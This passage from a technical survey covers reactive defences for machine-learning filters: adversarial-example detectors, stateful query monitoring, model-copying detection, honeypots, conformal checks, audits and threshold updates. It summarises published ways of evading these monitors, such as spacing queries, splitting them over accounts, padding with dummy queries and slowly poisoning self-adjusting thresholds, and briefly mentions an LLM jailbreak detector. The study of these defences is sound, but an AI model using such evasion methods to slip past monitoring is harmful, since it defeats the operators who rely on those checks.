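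The result has other limits. A detector can still cover twice the distance that a classifier can, which may be useful. The proof requires a measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and the usual measure for adversarial patches (such as a sticker placed in a scene) lacks this property. The result also applies only to models that judge each input separately.

Tramèr's standard is much stricter than reactive defence requires. A robust detector has to withstand every possible change to an image, but an operator who only wants to learn of a new kind of attack can miss most instances of it, provided that some attackers are careless. If all of them adapt to the detector, the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will catch them.

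More recent designers have tried to prepare their detectors for such attackers. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copied an image classifier and trained the copy on images crafted to fool both models. The copy then serves as a verifier, and the system flags an image if the verifier assigns a low probability to the original's answer. Each check requires running each model only once.

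They then attacked the system directly on three sets of images. When the attacks limited the change to any one pixel, as in training, the verifier caught 22 to 29 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 39 to 47 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. Several older detectors attacked in the same way did substantially worse. When the attacks instead limited the total change to the image, and the false positive rate was again 1 per cent, the verifier caught less than 2 per cent on two of the sets and 47 per cent on the third.

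A detector that caught 22 per cent of attacks with 1 per cent false positives would give the invented filter 220 true alarms and 9,990 false ones a day, so only about 2 per cent of the alarms would be real. It would do better than detectors that fail completely against an informed attacker, but analysts could not check each alarm.

### Watching sequences of queries

The pattern of queries sent to a model can reveal an attack, even if each query looks harmless on its own. An attack on an image classifier often takes thousands of near-copies of one picture, which few honest users would send. Stateful detection stores past queries and looks for such near-copies.

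Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first such system for adversarial examples. A neural network reduces each image to 256 numbers, so that a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened version of it get similar numbers. For every new query, the system finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the system raises an alarm and the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of the training images would raise an alarm if they arrived in random order. Some earlier detection research had accepted a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

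Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually against the protected model, but one set off an average of 288 alarms and the other 6,377. An attacker would therefore need hundreds or thousands of accounts to make one adversarial example. Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own system by disguising each query so that it looked different but got the same answer from the model. Their best version succeeded 76 per cent of the time and still set off 97 alarms.

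Chen and colleagues calculated that an account sending images for 100 hours at 1,800 a minute, the fastest rate that Google's image service allowed, would fill 5.5 gigabytes of storage, which would cost the provider 14 cents a month.

The system cannot catch an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute model and sends only the finished image. It also does not help against an attacker who will accept any mistake. The classifier in the experiment was 92 per cent accurate, so it misclassified about one in every 13 ordinary pictures, and such an attacker could simply use one of those.

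Because the system examines each account separately, an attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by keeping one store for all users. It rounds each image's pixel values so that tiny changes disappear, then cuts the image into overlapping strips. It turns each strip into a hash, a short code that reveals nothing about the strip's contents, and keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. *Blacklight* rejects a query if its image shares more than 25 of these hashes with an earlier one. It uses a secret value to compute every hash, so attackers cannot compute the fingerprints themselves.

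Blacklight detected most attacks within two to seven queries, and the slowest kind after an average of 48. Its false positive rate was below 0.1 per cent. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues suggest emptying the store about once a day to save space, but a very patient attacker can then start again with no earlier queries on record.

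These results did not hold when attackers adapted to the defence. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested Blacklight, Chen and colleagues' system and two others against six known attacks. For the three systems that reject queries, they modified the attacks to account for rejections. At least one modified attack succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time on every combination of dataset and defence, whereas the unmodified attacks had never succeeded against Blacklight.

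The defences failed because attackers can learn from each rejection that their last query was too similar to an earlier one. After enough rejections, they know roughly how different the queries have to be. The modified attacks needed more queries, but at the prices of commercial image services the extra cost was usually less than a dollar and at most about $18. Chen and colleagues' system closes accounts instead of rejecting queries, so Feng and colleagues attacked it with newer methods that need fewer queries. The most efficient needed an average of two accounts.

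Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold, but every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time, and the false positive rate rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. At the invented filter's volume, that increase would mean about 9,000 false rejections a day instead of 2,000. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) showed that a broad class of these systems has a mathematical limit on how well it can detect attacks at a given false positive rate, so the trade-off is not due only to poor settings.

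A reactive defender could also record suspicious queries without rejecting them, an option these tests did not cover. The attacker would then learn nothing from the detector, and the operator could use the record of the attack in the next retraining. However, the attack may succeed in the meantime. Chen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the operator closes the account only after a delay, so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered the detector.

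Stateful detection also has trouble with honest users whose queries are similar, such as nearly identical successive frames from a surveillance camera. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) add a second check. Their system first collects similar queries, then looks for a pattern over time in the model's confidence scores. Attackers produce such a pattern because they choose each query based on the previous answer. Lee et al. expect no such pattern in the scores for camera frames.

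The system identified every attack sequence in tests and wrongly flagged at most 6 per cent of harmless ones, compared with 42 per cent for an earlier system. It also withstood Feng and colleagues' method. The second check lets the operator use a looser test of similarity without causing too many false alarms, which makes it harder for an attacker to space the queries far enough apart to avoid detection. But a 6 per cent rate is still high enough that, if 100,000 honest users each sent one sequence a day, the system could flag up to 6,000 of them.

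### Spotting attempts to copy a model

Attackers who query a model in order to copy it have less reason to send near-copies of one image. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for such attackers. It measures the distances between each client's queries and tests whether they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). An honest client's distances should roughly follow this distribution. An attacker who generates many artificial variations of a few real images produces a different distribution, which triggers an alarm.

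*PRADA* describes two ways to evade the detector. An attacker can add dummy queries that restore the bell curve, which takes 3 to 10 times as many queries in total. For instance, hiding 1,600 useful queries to a digit classifier took 14,274 dummy queries. An attacker can also divide the queries among several clients, since the detector examines each client separately.

The detector is less useful if the attacker generates images in some other way. *ES Attack* (2020) describes a copying method that starts from random noise and needs no real images. PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 images that this method sent to a digit classifier, and PRADA was too slow for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) likewise finds that PRADA's assumption suits attacks that mix real images with artificial ones. An operator could still use PRADA to make that kind of copying more expensive, but the absence of an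 alert would not mean that nobody was copying the model.

### Reports from outside

The detectors described so far look for inputs or queries that seem unusual. Honeypots, user complaints and warnings from other organisations can reveal attacks whose inputs or queries seem normal.

A honeypot largely avoids the base-rate problem because honest people have little reason to contact it. Suppose one in 100 email addresses that the hypothetical attackers write to is a decoy. The chance that at least one of their 400 successful messages a day reaches a decoy is about 1 − 0.99^400, or 98 per cent. With one decoy in 1,000 addresses, the chance is 33 per cent after one day and 98 per cent after ten. The operator can then run the filter on the captured message to see at once whether it would have got through.

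This calculation assumes that attackers choose their targets at random. A honeypot will probably miss an attack on a particular company's finance department, and attackers who recognise a decoy can avoid it or send it misleading samples. Somebody also has to keep the decoys convincing by giving the addresses a plausible history and placing them where attackers look for targets.

User complaints can reveal attacks on real victims, including targeted attacks, but most people don't complain. If one recipient in 100 reports a missed attack, the operator of the invented filter receives four useful complaints a day. If users also report one in 10,000 legitimate messages, perhaps newsletters they no longer want, the operator receives another 100 complaints, and only about 4 per cent of the total concern attacks. These may still be easy to find, since four people complaining on the same day about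 the same odd spelling will stand out.

Complaints are a poor way to detect attacks that victims do not notice. A victim of the Tycoon2FA kit, for example, sees an ordinary login and has nothing to report until the thief uses the account. Nobody complains about probing either. For attacks like these, the operator has to rely on the queries or on an investigation after the damage is discovered. Attackers can also submit false complaints, so an operator should check complaints before using them as labels.

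Sharing between organisations helps when attackers use the same trick in several places. If another company encounters a trick three days before it reaches the invented filter and passes on a sample, the operator can use those three days to prepare a fix. With a reaction time of seven days, this would stop 1,200 of the 2,800 attacks that would otherwise get through. The benefit depends on how quickly the other company notices the trick and how willing it is to share samples, since they may contain customers' private messages or reveal that its defences failed.

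Organisations can reduce the privacy problem by sharing hashes of known attacks instead of the attacks themselves, but a hash may stop matching after a small change. Biggio and Roli describe how this happened with image spam. When spammers sent large numbers of pictures containing text in 2006 and 2007, defenders quickly began blocking known pictures by their hashes. Spammers then added random noise to each picture, so the hashes no longer matched. Phishing blocklists have a similar weakness. Organisations can also share a description of how an attack works, but an analyst has to work that out first.

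## Checking decisions against training data and true labels

The operator learns from a honeypot sample or a complaint that an attack is getting through. The operator can compare the filter's decisions with the training data and with the true labels to find its other mistakes.

### Conformal evaluation

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, proposed a statistical check on whether decisions fit the training data, to detect that a malware classifier was going out of date before it made many mistakes. In the simplest form, called conformal evaluation, the defender sets aside some labelled examples as a calibration set and chooses a strangeness score, which measures how badly an input fits a class. For a linear classifier, the score can be the input's closeness to the decision boundary. For a collection of decision trees, it can be the share of trees that vote for another class.

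When the model assigns a new input to a class, the software compares the input's strangeness with that of the calibration examples in the same class:

p = (number of calibration examples at least as strange + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration examples in that class. If p is at or below a chosen threshold, the system rejects the decision, which means that it sets the item aside for an analyst or a further test.

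The three-word filter passes "che4p pills" with a score of 1.5. Since the filter flags emails at 3, a passed email with a higher score is closer to the boundary, so the score can measure how strange the email is. If 4 of 999 legitimate calibration emails score 1.5 or more, then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. An operator with a threshold of 0.01 sets the email aside because p is below the threshold.

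The added 1 stands for the new input. If it came from the same source as the 999 calibration emails, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it would be among the five strangest 0.5 per cent of the time. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) give a general guarantee that an ordinary input gets a p of t or less with probability at most t, whatever the model or the score. The operator can therefore estimate the workload beforehand. At a threshold of 0.01, the invented filter would set aside up to 9,990 of its 999,000 legitimate items a day.

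The guarantee covers only ordinary inputs. The number of attacks that get a low p depends on the strangeness score. If a spammer writes "che4p p1lls", the email scores 0, like any email that contains none of the three words, so p is high and the filter's decision stands.

Even for ordinary inputs, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets a defender might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that a defender has only one set, and an unlucky one can produce too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. They offer a stricter p-value whose guarantee holds for, say, 95 per cent of defenders, but it may miss more of the strange inputs.

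Bates and colleagues also warn against combining p-values carelessly. An operator might pool a day's p-values to see whether the traffic as a whole has changed. Fisher's test, a standard way to do this, assumes the p-values are independent, but here they all rely on the same calibration set. With three new inputs for every calibration example, a test designed to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time gives one 20.5 per cent of the time. By the same formula, pooling a million items checked against 999 examples would give a false alarm about 48 per cent of the time. Bates and colleagues show how to correct the test.

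### Tests on Android malware

The first tests of Transcend were easier than real use. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) found that the Android test had combined two separate collections of apps, so the malware changed much more abruptly than it normally would. The original method also trained a new classifier for every training example, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data.

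They developed faster versions. One uses a single calibration set and took 11.5 hours of processor time. Another divides the training data into ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each on nine parts, using the remaining part for calibration. This version accepts a decision only if more than half of the classifiers accept it, and it took about 36 hours.

Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on apps from the next four years. The dataset contained 259,235 apps, a tenth of them malicious. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of malware the classifier catches with the share of flagged apps that are malware. A perfect score is 1. Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in less than a year. Over the four years, the version with one calibration set averaged an F1 of 0.44 on all decisions and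 0.76 on those it kept. The version with ten classifiers averaged 0.48 and 0.95.

To achieve these gains, the system rejected about 26 of roughly 140 apps a day. At that rate, the invented filter would set aside more than 180,000 items a day. Barbero and colleagues chose thresholds that rejected less than 15 per cent of decisions during calibration, but rejections rose each year as the malware changed. When they chose thresholds to keep rejections low, the rejection rate stayed below 10 per cent, but the system accepted more wrong decisions.

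Any classifier will look better if it can skip the hard cases, so it matters whether the rejected decisions were wrong. With the single calibration set, the classifier would have labelled every rejected malicious app as legitimate. However, F1 does not count legitimate apps that were correctly passed, so these scores do not show how many legitimate apps the system rejected unnecessarily.

Barbero and colleagues also tried using the classifier's own probabilities to decide what to reject. F1 for the kept decisions averaged only 0.39 with one calibration set and 0.53 with ten classifiers. For a linear classifier like theirs, p-values and probabilities should both rank apps by distance from the boundary, so the p-values probably did better because calibration produced better thresholds for them.

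The calibration examples must also be representative of the inputs the model receives. DroidEvolver, an earlier Android malware detector, checks its decisions by comparing each app with a small store of apps it has already seen. When Barbero and colleagues tested this check, it rejected more correct decisions than it kept, which they attribute to the size of the store.

*FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal evaluation to network intrusion detection, where traffic changes quickly and the operator may have to recalibrate often. To save time, its new method trains one model on all the data and calculates the calibration scores from the same data. But models usually fit their own training examples better than new ones, so ordinary new traffic will tend to look stranger than it should, and the guarantee for ordinary inputs no longer holds.

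Analysts' time limits how many decisions a system can usefully reject. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play Store, while an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand. To set aside only 80 legitimate items a day, the invented filter would need a threshold of about 0.00008. It would also need about 12,500 calibration examples, because p cannot fall below 1/(n + 1) with n examples. The check would then catch only attacks that looked stranger than almost all legitimate items.

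McFadden and colleagues use rewards and penalties to train a model that can label an app legitimate or malicious, or reject it without classifying it. Each rejection carries a fixed penalty. If the model would have classified the app correctly, it also loses ten times the reward for a correct answer. If it would have been wrong, it gains a reward equal to a tenth of the penalty it avoided. The model therefore learns to reject only when it is likely to be wrong. In tests with rejection, it scored on average 14 points higher than standard classifiers on a 100-point scale, but the gain varied by about 13 points between settings.

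### Looking at an input's neighbours

Another way to check a decision is to look at the labels of the most similar training examples. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) does this at every layer of a neural network. An attack image may resemble images of its true class in the early layers and images of the wrong class in the later ones, and this disagreement can reveal the attack.

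For each layer, the software finds the 75 training examples that the network represents most similarly to the new input. The input's strangeness for a given label is the number of these neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label. For example, in a network with four layers, an image classified as a 6 has 300 neighbours, and if 290 of them are sixes, its strangeness is 10. The software then compares this number with the strangeness of 750 calibration images, much as in conformal evaluation, to get a p-value for the chosen class, which Papernot and McDaniel call its credibility.

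Credibility was low for images of a kind the network had not been trained on. For letters shown to a network trained on handwritten digits, credibility averaged 6 per cent, while the probability the network assigned to its answer averaged 33 per cent. For photographs of animals and objects shown to a network trained on house numbers, the averages were 15 and 52 per cent.

The neighbours can also help a human reviewer. One network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and the nearest training images showed basketball players with a ball in the air. Papernot and McDaniel also searched for images where the method confidently predicted a different label from the recorded one, and found several that were mislabelled or ambiguous. The same search could help an operator find errors in a filter's training labels.

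The check is weaker against an attacker who knows about it. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) designed an attack that moves an image towards training examples of the wrong class at every layer. Changing each pixel by up to a fifth of the range from black to white cut the method's accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.8 to 17.4 per cent.

Most of these attack images had a credibility below 0.1, but a threshold at that level let 28 per cent of them through. When the attack could change pixels by up to 0.3 of the range, 43 per cent got through. The threshold also reduced accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15 per cent, as expected, since a threshold of 0.1 should reject roughly a tenth of ordinary inputs. Sitawarin and Wagner had not tried to maximise the attack images' credibility, so an attacker who did would probably get more through.

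An attack that closely resembles legitimate training data will pass any check of this kind. The operator has to look at items that seem normal to find such attacks.

### Random audits

Operators tend to review only the items the filter has flagged. In the invented example, an analyst who checks every flagged item will confirm the 600 attacks the filter caught and find any legitimate items it blocked, but will find none of the 400 attacks it missed, because those were never flagged. From the flagged items alone, the analyst may be unable to tell whether the filter catches 60 per cent of attacks or all of them.

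The operator therefore has to check some passed items too. If a share m of them are attacks, k random checks have a chance of

1 − (1 − m)^k

of finding at least one. Here m is 400 out of 999,400, or about 0.0004. A 95 per cent chance takes about 7,500 checks, close to 3/m. At five minutes each, that is about 620 hours of work. A team that can check 80 items a day has a 3 per cent chance of finding a missed attack on any given day and needs 94 days to reach 95 per cent.

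Even then, the operator would have only a rough idea of how many attacks the filter misses. An audit of 7,500 items would find three missed attacks on average, and finding three is consistent with anything from about 80 to 1,200 missed attacks a day. If the audit found none, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that the filter missed no more than about 400 a day. Random audits are therefore slow to find a rare attack, but they can reveal one that every automatic check has missed.

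A stratified audit is a better use of the same hours. The operator divides the passed items into groups, checks a larger share of the more suspicious groups, and chooses items at random within each group. Suppose the 10,000 passed items with the lowest p-values contain 200 of the 400 missed attacks. Two per cent of this group are attacks, so about 150 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the team makes 40 of its 80 daily checks in this group, it has a 55 per cent chance of finding an attack there each day.

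To estimate the total, the operator has to multiply the share of attacks in each group by that group's size. After ten days, the team might have found eight attacks in 400 checks of the suspicious group and none in 400 checks of the rest. This suggests about 200 missed attacks a day in the suspicious group. Dividing eight by 800 and applying the result to all passed items would give about 10,000 a day, because this treats the suspicious group as typical.

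The other group could still contain up to about 7,400 attacks a day, even though none turned up in 400 checks. The operator should keep checking it, since a new attack method may well produce items that the filter classifies as ordinary.

Appeals help the operator find legitimate items that the filter wrongly blocked. If the filter blocks 999 such items a day and one sender in 20 appeals, the operator hears about 50 of them. Appeals are a poor measure of the false positive rate, because many senders never learn that a filter blocked their message and some attackers will appeal too. They don't reveal missed attacks, since nobody appeals against those. A service can also let users resolve some doubtful cases themselves. For fake accounts, Barbero and colleagues suggest asking the owner to solve a simple puzzle when the system is unsure, and demanding proof of identity only when it is confident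 that the account is fake.

### Expert reviewers

A small number of reviews can make a large difference if their results are used in retraining. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues tested this in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), using 1.1 million programs submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus scanners on each file. They retrained their detector every week and sent a reviewer some of the programs that the scanners had not flagged, preferring those the detector rated most suspicious.

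| Reviews a day, on average | Malware caught at a 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 80, reviewer always right | 89% |
| 80, reviewer recognises 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless programs | 82% |

With 80 reviews a day and an overall false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector also caught 44 per cent of 6,873 malware programs that all the scanners had missed when the programs first appeared. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it caught 32 per cent.

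In this experiment, Miller and colleagues simulated human reviewers by using the verdicts that antivirus scanners had reached at least eight months after a program first appeared. They added random errors to represent less reliable reviewers. Real analysts probably make more systematic mistakes, since an attacker can design a program to look harmless to them. The experiment had only about 1,200 new programs a day, so 80 reviews a day covered roughly one in 15. Miller and colleagues expect that a larger set of training data could need more reviews, although an operator could train on a sample instead.

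Reviewers' mistakes matter even more in a random audit because so few of the items are attacks (the base-rate problem). In an audit of 7,500 passed items, a reviewer who wrongly flags 5 per cent of legitimate items would report about 375 false attacks alongside three real ones. A second reviewer with the same error rate could reduce the 375 to about 19, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes often won't be independent, because the same unusual but harmless program can mislead both reviewers.

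Language models can review far more items than people can, but they make mistakes. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on reports of what 1,000 programs, half of them malicious, had done in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious software. Gemini caught 96.2 per cent of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8 per cent of the harmless programs, which Saul and colleagues consider too many for practical use. At that rate, the same audit of 7,500 items would produce about 660 false reports.

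Checking a model's reasoning against known examples can help catch errors. Gemini, for example, called a harmless program malicious partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. Saul and colleagues had Gemini write this suspicion as a rule, which flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless programs. They applied the same test to 13,998 rules that Gemini had written from known malware and kept only the 8,648 that worked properly and flagged no harmless program in the first month's data.

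A majority vote between the rules, Gemini's own judgement and a conventional classifier caught 96.4 per cent of malware, with a false positive rate of 0.03 per cent. The programs dated from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini's training data may have described some of the malware, and the results might be worse for new attacks.

### Labels that arrive late or change

Even a correct label may come too late to limit the damage. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes long queues for sandboxes, which cannot keep up with the number of new files, and even longer waits for the few human analysts. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that such delays make methods that track a malware classifier's error rate less useful, because these methods need the true labels immediately.

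Miller and colleagues measured how delays in labelling affect malware detection. Without reviewers, and at a 1 per cent false positive rate, their detector caught 76 per cent of malware when it trained only on labels available at the time. It caught 80 per cent when final labels arrived four weeks after each program first appeared, 84 per cent when they arrived after one week, and 92 per cent when they were available immediately. A test that trains a detector on old programs with today's labels therefore overstates how well it would have worked in use.

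A label may also change after it arrives. Of the programs that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6 per cent were flagged as malicious by at least five more scanners at the last scan than at the first, and only 0.25 per cent by at least five fewer. Antivirus companies try hard to avoid false alarms, so an early "malicious" label is fairly reliable, but a program first labelled "harmless" may be an attack that nobody has recognised yet.

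Miller and colleagues cite a report that scanners detected 66 per cent of malware within a day, 72 per cent within a week and 93 per cent within a month. If the same rates applied to the 400 attacks that the hypothetical filter misses each day, 136 would still be labelled harmless after a day and 28 after a month. An operator who checked the filter's decisions only once, the next day, would count those 136 misses as correct decisions. It is therefore worth storing the date and source of each label and rechecking the "harmless" ones after a few weeks.

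The source of the labels matters because labels are not always independent of the system under test. Miller and colleagues treated a program as malicious if at least four of 32 scanners eventually flagged it. A scanner's false alarm counted towards the four, which made its false positive rate look lower than it was. If analysts can see the filter's verdict before they give their own, they may simply agree with it, and the audit will miss the filter's mistakes.

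## Adjusting the decision boundary between retrainings

Once reviewers have confirmed some mistakes, the operator can correct the filter before the next full retraining by moving its decision threshold or by slightly changing its weights after each labelled mistake. Both methods can make the filter block more legitimate users, and attackers can adapt to both.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose the model gives an item a probability p of being an attack. Passing the item costs p × cFN on average, where cFN is the cost of a miss. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × cFP, where cFP is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

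p > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

This follows from the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is an attack probability of 0.01, so the operator should flag even an item that is 98 per cent likely to be legitimate. At that ratio, a shift that adds 999 false positives a day to the invented filter is worthwhile if it stops at least 11 of the 400 missed attacks.

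Costs can also differ from one item to the next. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system at Amazon that decides whether to pass an order or send it to an investigator. In a simplified version, it passes an order worth v if the probability of fraud is below

(c + f + vm) / (v(m + d) + f)

where c is the cost of an investigation, f the cost of annoying an honest customer, m the profit margin and d the share of the order's value lost to fraud. With c = $5, f = $20, m = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the threshold is 0.43 for a $50 order and 0.14 for a $500 order.

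If analysts can review doubtful items, the operator needs two thresholds. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, a 2025 paper, derives them for reviewers who make no mistakes. If a review costs a fifth as much as a false alarm, and a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the filter should pass items that score below 0.002, block those that score 0.8 or higher, and send the rest to analysts. The formula does not limit the analysts' hours, so a busy operator would have to narrow the range of scores sent for review.

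These rules need calibrated scores, which means that about 5 per cent of the items scored 0.05 are attacks. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives naive Bayes, which many spam filters have used, as an example of a poorly calibrated classifier. An operator with such a model can instead try every threshold on a set of labelled items and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. If the labels come from a stratified audit, the operator has to weight them by group. In the earlier example, a checked item from the suspicious group represents 250 items and one from the rest represents about 25,000, so a single attack found in the second group could move the threshold a lot.

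Another option is to choose the threshold by its false positive rate. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) recommends this because legitimate traffic is more plentiful than attacks and changes less. To set a false positive rate q with a relative error of at most r, the operator needs about 4/(r²q) legitimate examples. For a rate of 0.1 per cent with a relative error of at most a quarter, that is 64,000. In a test on card payments, a threshold meant to flag 0.1 per cent of legitimate transactions flagged 0.1005 per cent of new ones. The operator has to repeat the calibration after each retraining, because the same score may mean something different in the new model.

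The examples also have to be legitimate. A random sample of 64,000 items from the invented filter's traffic would include about 64 attacks, the same as the number of legitimate items the threshold is supposed to flag. An operator who did not remove the attacks could set the threshold much too high.

### When attacks become more common

A model trained when 0.1 per cent of traffic was malicious will give scores that are too low if the share rises to 1 per cent. The prior odds of an attack have then risen from 1:999 to 1:99, or about tenfold, so by Bayes' theorem the odds behind every score should rise by the same factor. For example, a score of 0.05 corresponds to odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 10.1 gives odds of 0.53, or a probability of 0.35. Instead of correcting the scores, the operator can get the same decisions by lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001.

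The correction can also magnify errors in the scores. If the model gives an item 0.05 when it should have given 0.03, the corrected scores are 0.35 and 0.24, so an error of 2 percentage points grows to 11. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that the error stays the same size in log odds but can grow or shrink as a probability.

Besides requiring calibrated scores, the method assumes that attacks become more common but look the same as before, which *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift. This assumption is reasonable when a spammer sends ten times as many copies of a familiar message. The assumption fails under evasion, because the attacker changes what the attacks look like.

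The correction can then go the wrong way. Some methods, such as that of *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), estimate the new attack rate from the model's scores, without labels. Suppose the invented filter caught all 1,000 daily attacks until the new trick appeared, and now catches 600. A method that assumed attacks still looked the same would estimate that they had become 40 per cent rarer and cut the odds accordingly. An item would then need an original score of about 0.017 to be flagged, instead of 0.01, so the filter would become more lenient when it was already missing attacks.

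The assumption also fails for real malware. Alam and colleagues found that their models were consistently less confident about malware than about harmless programs, which they attribute to malware changing more. Random audits are a safer way to estimate the attack rate, but they are slow.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Software can reset a threshold automatically as traffic changes. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested this on a detector of attacks on networks such as online communities. The threshold initially flagged 5 per cent of legitimate nodes, but when it was left unchanged, the rate rose to as much as 9.4 per cent as the data changed. Resetting the threshold from recent scores brings the rate back to 5 per cent by construction. In one of the tests with changing data, the detector still caught at least 95.5 per cent of one type of attack after the reset.

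A reset can also make the remaining decisions worse. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) compared fixed thresholds for referring doubtful programs to analysts with thresholds reset each month, aiming for 400 referrals a month. The monthly resets produced an average of 417, but the mean F1 of the decisions the classifiers kept was 31.5 out of 100, compared with 34.1 for the fixed thresholds. Most classifiers referred far fewer programs with a fixed threshold, and the extra referrals included correct decisions as well as mistakes.

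Some systems adjust the threshold after every item. It rises by η(1 − α) after an alarm and falls by ηα otherwise, where α is the target alarm rate and η sets the step size. In the long run, the alarm rate stays at α almost regardless of how the traffic changes. In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) proved how much this can hide changes in the scores. If every score suddenly rises by δ, the system raises only about δ/η extra alarms before it treats the new level as normal. With η = 0.1 and δ = 2, that is 20 alarms. If scores rise by 0.0001 with each item, the alarm rate rises from a target of 1 per cent to only 1.1 per cent, however high the scores eventually go. Smaller steps give the operator more alarms to notice, but they also increase the number caused by harmless changes.

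*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) describes a detector for energy-forecasting models that updates its threshold from each input it judges harmless. This improved detection in tests, but an attacker might be able to poison the threshold gradually, as with the self-updating face recogniser.

### Updating the weights after each mistake

Moving the threshold changes the treatment of every item with a given score. Online updating instead changes the weights after each labelled item, so the scores of similar items move most. Goodman and Yih (2006), in *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, used logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum w·x into a probability:

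p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

When the true label y arrives (1 for an attack, 0 for a legitimate item), the software changes the weights to

w + rate × (y − p) × x

A confident mistake therefore causes a large change and a confident correct answer hardly any.

A filter with two features might have weights w = (0.5, −1) and a learning rate of 0.5. An attack with features x = (1, 2) has a weighted sum of −1.5 and a score of 0.18. After an analyst labels it an attack, the software adds 0.5 × 0.82 × (1, 2), or about (0.41, 0.82), to the weights, which become (0.91, −0.18). The same attack now scores 0.63.

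The score of a legitimate item with features (0, 1) also rises, from 0.27 to 0.45, although nobody labelled it or anything like it. The second feature used to be a strong sign of a legitimate item, and the attacker had included a lot of it, as a spammer might add "meeting" to an advertisement. The update removed most of that feature's negative weight, so if the threshold is 0.4, the filter now blocks the item.

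Smaller steps do not solve this problem. At a rate of 0.02, which Goodman and Yih typically used, one update raises the attack's score only from 0.18 to 0.19. The attack would need about 23 updates to reach 0.5, and by then the legitimate item would score 0.40. Updating on labelled legitimate items helps more. At the original rate of 0.5, if the operator follows the first update with one on the item (0, 1), labelled legitimate, that item's score falls from 0.45 to 0.40 and the attack's falls from 0.63 to 0.52. An operator who updates only on missed attacks will gradually raise the scores of many legitimate users.

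Goodman and Yih tested the method on two collections of email. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it missed 1.72 per cent of spam in the first collection, slightly better than the best entry in an earlier competition. In the second, it missed 6.6 per cent, while the best entry missed 3.56 per cent. The filter received the true label after every message, which real filters rarely do, and because the emails were recorded, spammers could not react to its updates.

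Butler and colleagues use a more elaborate version to combine several fraud indicators. It adjusts the weights in larger steps when they are less certain, and it can gradually discount old orders. They tested it on artificial data in which a nearly perfect indicator and a nearly useless one swapped roles partway through. A model with fixed weights never recovered, while both updating versions did, and the one that discounted old data recovered faster. Butler and colleagues also report a visible fall in fraud losses after Amazon began using the system.

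Online updates can also work quickly on language models' safeguards. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a jailbreak detector needed between 2 and 38 updates, with a median of 2, to reach its best detection rate on each new wave of attacks. The researchers separately tracked its performance on familiar prompts, because a detector that blocked every prompt would have a perfect detection rate.

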